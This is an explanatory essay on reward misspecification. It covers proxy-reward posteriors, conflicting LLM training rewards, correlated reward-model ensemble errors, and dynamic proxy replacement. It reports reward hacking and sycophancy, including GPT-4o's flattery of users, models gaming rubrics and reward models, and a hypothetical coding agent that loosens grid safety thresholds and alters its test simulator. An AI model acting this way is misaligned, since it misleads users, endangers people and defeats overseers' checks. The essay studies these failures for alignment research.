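Impact(s, a) = E[ max( Q_w(s, nothing) − Q_w(s, a), 0 ) ]

Here Q_w is the total reward the agent can still earn under the weights w after taking the action, "nothing" means doing nothing for one step, and the expectation is over the posterior. The agent picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) − λ · Impact(s, a), where λ sets the importance of keeping options open.

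The original method subtracts the penalty from the reward, which discourages any plan with a large impact. The adapted version applies the penalty only when the agent picks its next action. The agent can then start a plan with a large impact and stop just before the irreversible step, where it could ask for more information.

They tested the planner in a small simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough and dough into either cake or avocado toast. It can also turn flour directly into pasta. None of these steps can be reversed.

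Suppose a dish is worth 1 point if Alice wants it, she wants either cake or toast with equal probability, and λ is 1. Making dough keeps both dishes possible, so it has no impact and the robot makes it. Baking a cake would then earn half a point on average, but the chance of ruining the toast subtracts the same amount, so the robot does better by waiting. If there were a 10% chance that Alice wanted pasta instead, making dough would have an impact of about 0.1. With the discount of 0.98 per step used in the experiment, waiting one step loses only about 0.01 points, so the robot would wait instead of making dough.

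### The cooking experiment

In one test, the first proxy gave 3 points for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, while the second gave 0 for cake, 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. Neither proxy alone would make the robot cook pasta. But if both weights of 3 were mistakes, the true reward would be 0 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta. A planner that guards against this should keep the flour so that the robot can still make pasta.

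The Gaussian method, uniform points, MIRD-IF and convex combinations of mix-and-match rewards all did so. MIRD and convex combinations of the two proxies led the robot to make dough. The additive method gave the planner only one reward, so the robot had no reason to preserve options and went on to make cake or toast.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then judged the same setup by the strong form of informativeness, which requires the opposite behaviour. Neither proxy leads the robot to make pasta, so an informative posterior should rule out pasta and the robot should make dough. The methods that passed the robustness test failed this one, and MIRD passed. The right action depends on how the designer went wrong, because pasta is a real possibility if errors affect individual weights independently, whereas the robot can safely use the flour if each proxy is right about one of two tasks.

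In another test, the proxies agreed that cake was good. One gave 1 point for it, and the other, which an algorithm had inferred from the cake already in the kitchen, gave about 0.1. Every method except the Gaussian one led the robot to make another cake. The Gaussian posterior had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which left a 22% chance that cake was bad, so the robot did not make one. The same assumed error of 1 made the Gaussian method overconfident about the flights, where weights differed by 8, and too cautious here, where all the weights were small.

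The last test examined how well each method balanced the two proxies. One proxy gave 1 point for toast and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 points for cake. Ideally, the robot would make dough and then stop. The additive method always led to toast. The larger toast reward dominated least often with MIRD and MIRD-IF, because they mix behaviours, so the size of the weights has little effect. But the robot sometimes did nothing. If it made toast in every simulated trajectory in a set, the fitted reward could penalise cake and dough, and the planner then avoided making dough.

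The experiment used one tiny kitchen and five random seeds per setting, and each test targeted a particular desideratum, so it mostly confirms that the methods have the properties the analysis predicts. It didn't test intermediate tradeoffs or asking questions. MIRD also needs a known environment with a manageable number of states, and it has to solve an inverse reinforcement learning problem for every sample, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect to be too slow for realistic problems.

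### Conflicting reward signals in language-model training

Companies that train language models with reinforcement learning also combine several rewards, usually without a posterior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept this behaviour in check. It withdrew the update within days.

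*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the weights in a weighted sum of rewards must be tuned by hand, and that the rewards may pull the model in conflicting directions. The weights may also not have the intended effect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. When rewards are summed, GRPO favours whichever reward varies most, so *MO-GRPO* (2025) rescales each reward by its variance. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) finds a similar imbalance when a language model grades responses against a list of criteria. Equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally because the grader separates good from bad responses more sharply on some criteria than on others.

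In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Brevity was easier to learn, so the models learned it first, and accuracy dropped early in training. Lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how many answers were too long. Giving the brevity reward only to correct answers worked better. With this change and their own training method, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a hard competition benchmark rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. *ORPG* (2026) instead computes a separate training update for each reward and, when two updates conflict, removes the conflicting part. If one reward has priority, its update stays as it is.

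Other methods turn one of the rewards into a constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out the objective of Safe RLHF, which maximises a helpfulness reward while keeping the average harm score below a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) shows how the standard solution turns the constraint back into a weighted sum, in which training adjusts the weight on safety in response to violations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average exceeds the limit. Because both this method and Safe RLHF constrain the average rather than each response, a model can meet a limit of 0.1 on a harm scale from 0 to 1 while giving a fully harmful answer one time in ten. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*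 (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint with high probability.

For questions without a single right answer, developers often use rubrics, which are checklists that another language model applies to each response. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares adding up the weighted criteria with letting the grader form an overall score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how adding them up can fail on medical questions. Training raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Because the criteria were added up, the model could make up for missing the key decision by including easy advice. When the experimenters edited answers from the untrained model, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

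The proposed fix groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them and avoids a specified failure. This raised the rubric score to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion. Both methods let failure on certain criteria cancel the credit for others. As in pooling, the risk is that a good response loses that credit because the grader misjudges one of those criteria.

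All these methods resemble the additive one by the standards of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, because each produces a single training signal instead of a distribution. A response that is best under every reward stays best under a weighted sum, and under a constraint or veto that it satisfies. This corresponds to the medium form of informativeness. The methods don't preserve mix-and-match rewards or a range of tradeoffs. Rescaling the rewards prevents one from dominating because of its scale, but the model still learns one compromise, with no record that the rewards disagreed.

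Adding the two rewards may be acceptable when they stand for separate goals. For example, a user may want answers that are both correct and short, and someone then has to decide how much each counts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that supports adding correctly specified utility functions. OpenAI, by contrast, used thumbs-up ratings as evidence of whether a response was good, so their conflict with the primary signal was a reason to doubt one of the two signals.

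*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to treating rewards as evidence. Its method infers a response's overall quality from which criteria it meets, much as a statistical model of an exam infers a student's ability from which questions they answered correctly. On hard and very hard criteria in medicine and science, the method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO. But its statistical model assumes that meeting any criterion indicates higher quality, so it cannot represent two criteria that contradict each other.

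## What happens when all the proxies share the same mistake?

If several proxies share a mistake, combining them concentrates the posterior on objectives that contain it. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct only if the proxies are conditionally independent, which Ratner and colleagues call a reasonable simplifying assumption. Because the proxies agree on the mistake, there is no contradiction to show that something is wrong, and their agreement looks like good evidence.

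### How the assumption fails

An engineer who has tuned a reward for the kitchen will probably start with the same weights in the living room and change only those that look wrong. Any weight that stays the same may reflect one decision rather than two.

Even proxies written from scratch will share a mistake if the designer holds the same false belief throughout. Someone who wrongly thinks the robot's wheels can't damage grass will write a low grass penalty for every map, however carefully they study each one.

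A faulty sensor can also cause all the proxies to share a mistake. Suppose a camera registers shaded grass as gravel. The designer sees a low grass count for routes that cross the shade, and approves those routes in every environment. The inference uses feature counts from the same camera, so it repeats the designer's mistake.

The features may also leave out something the designer cares about, such as noise. The designer's dislike of noise may then influence all the proxies, making them independent given the full objective but not given only the part that the features can express.

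### Counting one decision twice

In the grass-and-gravel example, the proxy for environment A was 3.28 times as probable if grass is costly as if it isn't, which raised the probability that grass is costly from 0.50 to 0.77. Suppose the designer copies this proxy to a second map with the same layout, without checking what the robot does there. If the analyst counts the copy as independent evidence, the ratio becomes 3.28 × 3.28 ≈ 10.8 and the probability rises to 0.91. With five identical proxies counted this way, the probability exceeds 0.997, although only the first contained any information.

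This does more harm when the copied weight is an omission. If the designer writes 0 for grass in environment A, the robot crosses the grass, and the probability that the true objective penalises grass falls to 0.14. A worst-case planner that draws 20 samples from this posterior still has a 95% chance of drawing at least one that penalises grass. If the designer copies the 0 to four more maps and the analyst counts it five times, the probability falls to about 0.0001, and the same planner has only a 0.2% chance of drawing such a sample.

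### Discounting repeated evidence

A simple remedy is to lower β. With β at 0.22, two copies of the grass proxy give a probability of 0.77, the same as one copy gives with β at 0.5. But this also weakens independent evidence. A new proxy for environment B would raise the probability that gravel carries a penalty to 0.64 instead of 0.77. β would also have to fall further with every added copy.

Lowering β doesn't change the actions of some planners. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers a person's preferences from orders. The paper proves that if the robot acts only on the weights that best fit the orders, its actions don't depend on the β it assumes, because a different β only rescales those weights. The same reasoning applies to proxies if the weights can take any size, since β and the weights enter the observation model only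 as a product.

The analyst can instead model the copying, by letting the second proxy depend on the first. A simple version is

P(p2 | w, p1, E2) = c · [p2 = p1] + (1 − c) · P(p2 | w, E2)

Here c is the probability that the designer copies the previous proxy without checking it, and the bracket equals 1 if the proxies are identical and 0 otherwise. With c at 0.5, an identical second proxy has probability 0.72 if the true objective penalizes grass and 0.57 if it doesn't. The ratio is only 1.27, so the posterior probability of a penalty rises from 0.77 to 0.81. A second proxy that differs from the first can't be a copy, so it counts as independent evidence. But designers often change one weight and leave the rest, so a realistic model would need a separate copying probability for each weight.

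Treating the copied proxy as a joint proxy for both maps is not enough. The joint-design formula gives 0.89 because it assumes the designer considered the robot's behaviour on both maps.

A mistaken belief calls for a shared error term, which affects all the proxies together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the designer is wrong about grass and writes every proxy accordingly. After N proxies that penalise grass, the likelihood ratio is

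(0.9 · 3.28^N + 0.1) / (0.1 · 3.28^N + 0.9)

This approaches 9 as N grows, so the probability that grass is costly never exceeds 0.90. The table compares the models for identical proxies written for maps like A.

| Number of proxies | Independent | 50% chance that each later proxy is a copy | 10% chance of a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
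| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Under the copying model, the probability still approaches 1 as proxies are added, because some of them are probably written from scratch, but a shared mistake keeps it below a fixed limit. An analyst could estimate the copying probability from a record of the designer's edits, but the 10% chance of a shared mistake has to come from another source. This is because a designer who is right about grass can write exactly the same proxies as one who has the opposite preference and consistently gets it wrong.

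### When the robot has no feature for what matters

An error term for grass can't help with noise if the robot doesn't measure noise. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models could leave out features that matter. The true reward depended on ten features, but the robot's model contained anywhere from one to twenty. At each step, a fallible person ordered one of ten actions. The robot estimated the person's weights on the features in its model from the orders so far, then took the action that scored highest under its estimate, even if the person had ordered a different one. Milli and colleagues measured how much more reward this robot earned than one that always obeyed.

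With the right ten features, the robot learned to correct the person's mistakes and did better than the obedient robot. It could do worse than the obedient robot when features were missing, because it overrode correct orders. Hadfield-Menell repeats the analysis in his dissertation and reports that the robot with missing features never recovered and was still wrongly correcting the person at step 100. Irrelevant extra features did much less damage. At step 10 they made the robot too obedient, so it missed mistakes it could have corrected, but this loss had disappeared by step 100.

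A simpler case shows why more evidence doesn't help. Suppose a person always orders the better of two routes and cares equally about speed and quiet, which vary independently. The robot measures only speed. As orders accumulate, it becomes certain that the person likes speed, which is true. But if the differences in speed and quiet follow the same normal distribution, the faster route is better only 75% of the time. The other quarter of the orders are for the slower route, and the robot wrongly overrides them because, under its model, they can only be mistakes by the person.

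Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. If the robot has the right features, weights fitted to a single order should favour the ordered action, except in the rare cases where no weights could make that action best. The robot therefore obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often the fitted weights favour the ordered action. If the weights fail this test too often, the robot concludes that its features are probably incomplete and keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the original when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

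The test doesn't carry over directly to reward design, because a single proxy's own weights always explain it perfectly. A missing feature can show up only when the analyst compares several proxies. If a designer dislikes noise, and gravel is noisy in one room but not in another, the proxies for the two rooms may imply incompatible gravel penalties. If gravel is equally noisy in every development environment, the proxies will agree, and the robot will avoid quiet gravel and accept other sources of noise.

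### Restoring the missing doubt

To address this, Milli and colleagues recommend giving the robot more features than it seems to need. The posterior then stays uncertain about any feature that didn't vary during development, as it did about lava in Lavaland.

Risk-averse planning can act only on uncertainty that the posterior already contains. If no candidate objective includes a weight for noise, a loud route and an otherwise identical quiet one score the same under every sample, including the worst. Risk-averse planning therefore complements a richer set of features but can't replace it.

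Adding features also has drawbacks. The robot in the simulation had 100 orders to learn from when working out that some features were irrelevant, whereas a designer may write only five proxies. With more features, a cautious planner will also meet unfamiliar values more often. If each of 20 features independently has a 10% chance of taking an unfamiliar value in a new room, 88% of rooms will contain at least one. The robot may then avoid many harmless things. Even a long list of features can also omit the one that matters.

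### Ensembles of learned reward models

Shared mistakes are easier to study in *reward models*, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. A language model trained to score well on a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so that the score rises while the quality of the responses falls, which is called *over-optimisation*. Researchers combine several reward models into an *ensemble* in the hope that the models make different errors.

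Early results were encouraging. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained five smaller ones on its preferences. They then used the ensemble to pick the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 responses and checked the choice against the large model. Taking the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, prevented over-optimisation even when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the scores did not prevent it when the training data included those wrong labels. When they trained a language model on the scores instead, the two cautious methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model to prevent it.

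The five reward models shared their training data and pretrained network, and differed only in their random seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used preferences from human raters to test whether different seeds gave enough variety. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and made five reward models from each one for every task, which gave 25 per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models with different pretraining disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

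Ensembles whose members had different pretraining worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in later training. In a summarisation task, responses chosen by the largest reward models beat the original model's 90% of the time with different pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model. The reference-point problem appeared here too, because human comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore had to give the reward models a common zero before taking a minimum or median.

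Some errors survived in every ensemble. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in a helpful assistant's training data, but roughly 50% of its responses after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these patterns, so neither averaging the scores nor taking the minimum could discourage them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the responses far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. Their main evaluator was also trained on the same preference data, and a language model without that training detected more of the problem.

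Later ensemble designs need less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on one shared network, and *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other methods that average the parameters of several reward models or route each response to specialised parts of a single model. However, members that share a network are more likely to make the same mistakes.

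Using models from different developers should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or architecture, but also if they are individually accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. These were legal questions rather than reward scores, and including weaker models also hurts a majority vote.

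Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what correlation does to an average score. If J judges each have error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² · ( 1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J )

With ρ at 0.5, five judges reduce the variance only to 0.6σ², compared with 0.2σ² for independent judges, and no number of judges can bring it below 0.5σ². The *effective number* of judges, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent judges that would do equally well. For these five judges, it is about 1.7. In a test of real reward models, four judges did as well as about 1.5 independent ones.

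Optimisation makes the remaining error more important because a longer search has more chances to find a response that all the judges overrate, even though the errors are no larger. If a system picks the best-scoring of K responses, and the error of the mean has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most √(2v · log K) on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. For five judges with ρ at 0.5 and σ at 1, this limit is about 2.0 for 32 responses and 2.9 for 1,024.

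Afrin and Shihab also tried ensembles on school mathematics problems, where they could check the answers. Ensembles of five judges chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and overstated quality much less. None of the alternatives they tried, including taking the minimum score and penalizing disagreement, clearly chose better answers than the plain average. The plain average picked a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, while a perfect judge would have picked one for about 37%. The responses came from a small model that rarely solved the problems, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

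### What agreement can establish

Afrin and Shihab split each judge's error into a part shared by all the judges and a part unique to that judge. Disagreement depends only on the unique parts. The table gives three cases with five judges and a total error variance of 1 for each judge.

| Shared variance | Individual variance | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
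| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The judges agree most when their average is least accurate. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal the shared error. If every judge overrates long answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as if long answers really were 2 points better.

Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality, which has errors too. If a single outside judge is noisy, its noise looks like an error shared by all the others, so the estimate that four judges are worth 1.5 independent ones may be too low. Two outside judges with unrelated errors would solve this problem, but they are hard to find. The two that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

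If a designer writes five proxy rewards, setting each one afresh, and they match, that is good evidence against a slip such as a misplaced slider, because the same slip is unlikely to happen five times. It is only weak evidence against a false belief, faulty measurement or omission that affected all five. A different sensor, a map with terrain that the others lacked, or another person would provide a more useful check. In the example with a 10% chance of a shared mistake, the probability that the true objective penalizes grass is 0.90 after five proxies from one designer, and a sixth from the same designer does not change it. One matching proxy from a second designer, whose chance of the same mistake is also 10% but independent, raises it to 0.96.

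## What can a designer achieve by replacing the objective as the world changes?

If all the proxies written in advance leave out the same thing, combining them can't restore it. But a designer who watches the machine at work may notice the damage and write a new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that a machine that keeps optimising one incomplete proxy can make its designer worse off without limit. The designer can instead make steady gains by repeatedly replacing the proxy and, with a further restriction on the machine, can reach the best possible state. These gains require the machine to waste nothing, move slowly and always accept the new proxy, and the designer to see everything that matters.

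Economists have studied a similar problem in contracts, which rarely cover everything the parties care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) proposes applying their work to AI. Hadfield-Menell gives the example of a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The teacher may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Designers make a similar omission when they treat "get coffee" as one task, although they also want the robot not to make a mess. A designer who replaces the proxy fills gaps in the machine's objective, much as courts and social norms fill gaps in a contract.

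### When a fixed proxy causes unlimited loss

In the model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the true objective U rises with each of them. The attributes share limited resources. A function C measures a state's resource use, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum. The proxy includes at most J attributes, where J < L. The machine changes the state gradually until the proxy approaches its highest possible value, and the designer knows nothing else about its behavior.

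For example, a household robot might work 12 hours a week, spending *a* hours on cooking, *b* on cleaning and *c* on gardening. The true objective is ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, so doubling the time spent on any task adds about 0.69. The robot currently divides its time as (2, 4, 6), for a utility of 3.87. The best division is (4, 4, 4), for a utility of 4.16.

The designer writes the proxy ln a + ln b, which leaves out gardening. The robot can always raise this proxy by moving time from gardening to the other two tasks. It may pass through (4, 4, 4), but it continues until gardening reaches its minimum.

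| Minimum hours of gardening | Final division | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (5, 5, 2) | 3.91 |
| 1 | (5.5, 5.5, 1) | 3.41 |
| 0.1 | (5.95, 5.95, 0.1) | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | (5.9995, 5.9995, 0.001) | −3.32 |

With a minimum of 2 hours, the designer still ends up slightly better off than at the start. As the minimum approaches zero, the loss grows without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that every incomplete proxy has this effect if U and C meet one condition. For any utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be *compact*, which means that it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any u, the utility ends at or below u if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is because some state is best for the proxy among all those with utility of at least u, and the machine can improve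 on it by taking a little more from an omitted attribute. The states it finally prefers must therefore have utility below u. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is an incomplete proxy that the machine can push as high as possible while the true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that the increase uses. In the household example, the sensitivities are 1/a, 1/b and 1/c, or 0.50, 0.25 and 0.17 at the start. The condition holds if

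- each sensitivity never rises, and falls toward zero, as its attribute grows;
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute;
- every unit of increase in an attribute uses at least some fixed amount of resources.

If the designer instead valued every hour of work equally, with U = a + b + c, moving an hour from one task to another would not change U. A proxy that left out gardening would then do no harm.

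Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If the site starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), its utility is 18. A machine that optimises revenue and engagement, keeping the two equal, can first raise utility to 20, with all four attributes at 5. Utility then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and community well-being drop to zero. A proxy made of any other two attributes ends at the same utility. The loss is limited because pushing an attribute below zero would use resources rather than free them.

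Hadfield-Menell suggests that such early gains may partly explain why optimisation tends to work well in the short term. Designers write objectives that suit conditions close to the present, and problems arise once the world has changed enough.

### How much information a safe fixed proxy needs

A designer might hope to avoid these losses by writing a better proxy at the start. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* calculates how much information about the true objective such a proxy would have to contain. The calculation assumes that the proxy can depend on anything about the outcome, but that the designer must write it before the machine learns what it can do in its environment. The machine then learns the environment completely and chooses whatever scores highest on the proxy.

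The paper defines a catastrophe as an average true reward below some threshold V, which lies between the scores of two baselines. In the first, a machine acts without any knowledge of its environment or goal, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would probably fall over and stay there. In the second, a very capable machine optimises an arbitrary reward function and may rearrange the whole world to do so. True rewards lie between −1 and 1. In the cases the paper covers, the second baseline scores close to 0 and the first scores well above it.

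To stay above the threshold, the proxy must satisfy

information about the true objective ≥ (1/p) · D(V ‖ v)

Here v is the average reward in the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two distributions are, in this case two coin flips with probabilities V and v of heads. Each outcome has some probability that a capable machine could bring it about if it tried, averaged over environments, and p is the highest of these averages.

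The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome is attainable in only one environment in a million, the proxy has to lead to a good outcome in each of about a million cases.

With V at 0.5 and v at 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. The proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits if p is one in a million, and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. If the designer conveys the objective by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice supplies at most about one bit. A large company could perhaps collect 2.3 million choices, but hardly 2.3 billion. In the paper's own illustration, which is far more extreme, each outcome takes terabytes of information to specify, and there are millions or billions of outcomes. So whether the theorem rules out a safe proxy in practice depends on quantities that the paper illustrates but doesn't measure.

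The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about similar ones. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that share a reward, and the same bound applies with groups in place of single outcomes. The paper argues that a group may be as hard to attain as any outcome in it. But if even one group, such as the outcomes in which little changes, were attainable in nearly every environment, p would be close to 1 and the bound would shrink to about 2.3 bits.

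Limiting the machine's capabilities can help. The paper proves that, for any positive amount of information, some proxy containing no more than that amount can lead to better results than the first baseline if the machine optimises it only weakly. The proof requires that the uninformed policies that look equally good beforehand sometimes differ in their actual results. It shows that a suitable strength of optimisation exists, but not how to find it. The household designer has the same difficulty, since the fixed proxy would do no harm if the robot happened to stop at (4, 4, 4).

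In another of the paper's examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can correct any such failure once it is known, but can't list them all in advance. The paper recommends updating the objective continually, but leaves open the conditions under which this would prevent a catastrophe. Because models that stop learning before deployment don't explicitly optimise an objective afterwards, the paper also leaves open whether they are safe.

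### The dynamic incentive protocol

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a partial answer to the question about updating, in their own model. Their *dynamic incentive protocol* repeats three steps at regular intervals:

1. The designer sees the state of the world and its history so far, and sends the machine either a proxy or the signal Off.
2. If the signal is Off, the machine stops changing the world. Otherwise it chooses a path along which the proxy rises, if possible, toward its highest attainable value. If the proxy is the same as before, the machine stays on its earlier path.
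3. The machine follows the path until the next interval begins.

If the designer sends the same proxy every time, this model reduces to the earlier one. The machine is a latest-proxy planner, which drops each proxy when the next one arrives and doesn't use the sequence to infer a single true objective.

In the results below, the designer writes each proxy by fixing the omitted attributes in the true objective at their current values. In the household example, a proxy that includes only cooking is ln a plus a constant.

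Without further assumptions, the protocol doesn't guarantee the designer any gain. In the worst case, the robot adds one second of cooking, cuts gardening to almost nothing and leaves the remaining hours unused. This raises the proxy but makes the designer much worse off. Since this could happen in any interval, however short, the best guaranteed gain is zero, which the designer gets by sending Off immediately.

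Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the machine to be *efficient*. It may not move to a state if another possible state does at least as well on the proxy while changing at least one attribute less and none more. An efficient robot takes time from gardening only to spend it on a task that the proxy includes. The requirement also excludes many ordinary accidents, such as breaking a vase when the robot could have cleaned just as well without breaking it.

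With an efficient machine, the designer should include the most sensitive attributes in the objective. Near the current state, each hour the robot moves from an omitted task to an included one then adds more utility than it removes. The gain is proportional to the size of the change, while the error from treating the sensitivities as constant grows with the square of that size, so a small enough change always helps.

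Suppose the designer can include only one task. Cooking has the highest sensitivity at (2, 4, 6), so the designer sends a proxy for cooking. If the robot takes the extra time from gardening, it can reach (4, 4, 4). But it may take the time from cleaning and reach (3, 3, 6), where the utility is 3.99. Cooking and cleaning are equally sensitive there, so if the designer includes either one, the robot may take time from the other and lower the utility. No single-task proxy is certain to help, so a cautious designer sends Off.

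In general, the guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are all equally sensitive. If the designer could include two tasks, the next proxy at (3, 3, 6) would cover cooking and cleaning, and the robot could score higher on it only by taking time from gardening. The guarantee would then last until (4, 4, 4). The designer in the first case stops short of the optimum because the proxy can include only one task.

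### How fast the machine may move

The guarantee applies only near the current state, so the robot must not leave that neighbourhood before the designer can respond. If it moves at a speed of at most ε and the designer checks at intervals of length δ, every state within a distance of εδ has to be safe.

Moving time from cleaning to cooking raises the utility only if the robot moves fewer hours than the difference between the hours spent on the two tasks. At (2, 4, 6), that difference is 2 hours. A robot that moves half an hour per interval reaches (3, 3, 6) after two intervals, and the designer can stop it there. A robot that moves 3 hours per interval reaches (5, 1, 6) before the designer's first check, and the utility has by then fallen from 3.87 to 3.40.

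The safe speed also drops as the state improves. A robot that moves 1.5 hours reaches (3.5, 2.5, 6), which is better than the start, but the difference is now only 1 hour. If the designer then sends a proxy for cleaning and the robot moves 1.5 hours back, it returns to (2, 4, 6) and loses the whole gain. As the sensitivities become more equal, either the robot has to slow down or the designer has to check more often.

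### Adding a limit on side effects

A different restriction, *impact minimisation*, requires the machine to hold all the omitted attributes constant. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in the true objective, so over-optimisation can't occur. But the machine may be able to improve very little. With a proxy for cooking alone, the robot can't do anything, because all 12 hours are in use and it isn't allowed to take any from the other tasks. With a proxy for cooking and cleaning, it reaches (3, 3, 6) and stops.

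Replacing the proxy removes this obstacle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the designer include the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy at each interval, so the machine moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most. At (2, 4, 6), cooking is the most sensitive attribute and gardening the least. The robot holds cleaning at 4 hours, divides the other 8 equally between cooking and gardening, and reaches (4, 4, 4) directly.

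Other starting points take longer. From (2, 3, 7), the robot goes to (4.5, 3, 4.5), then (3.75, 3.75, 4.5), then (4.125, 3.75, 4.125), getting closer to (4, 4, 4) with every proxy. The general proof assumes that U is concave and C is convex, which means roughly that returns diminish and marginal costs don't fall. The process can settle only at a state where all the sensitivities are equal and no resources are left over, and under these assumptions no possible state is better than that one.

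| Arrangement, starting from (2, 4, 6) | Final division | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Off immediately | (2, 4, 6) | 3.87 |
| Fixed proxy for cooking and cleaning, with at least 0.1 hours of gardening | (5.95, 5.95, 0.1) | 1.26 |
| Proxy for cooking, efficient robot takes time from cleaning, then Off | (3, 3, 6) | 3.99 |
| Proxy for cooking, efficient robot takes time from gardening, then Off | (4, 4, 4) | 4.16 |
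| Proxy for cooking and cleaning, gardening held constant | (3, 3, 6) | 3.99 |
| Proxy for cooking and gardening, cleaning held constant | (4, 4, 4) | 4.16 |

A real machine would have trouble holding the omitted attributes constant, because the designer hasn't told it what they are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this difficulty is fundamental when those attributes are many and unknown. They also say that reaching the optimum requires the assumptions behind both methods, each of which is hard to put into practice.

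### What the designer must see, know and control

The protocol assumes that the designer sees every attribute but can write only some of them into a proxy. This is plausible when people recognise a bad result that they couldn't have described beforehand. It is less plausible for the content-ranking website, where the proxy omits community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely challenging to measure. For the same reason, the designer may not notice when it declines.

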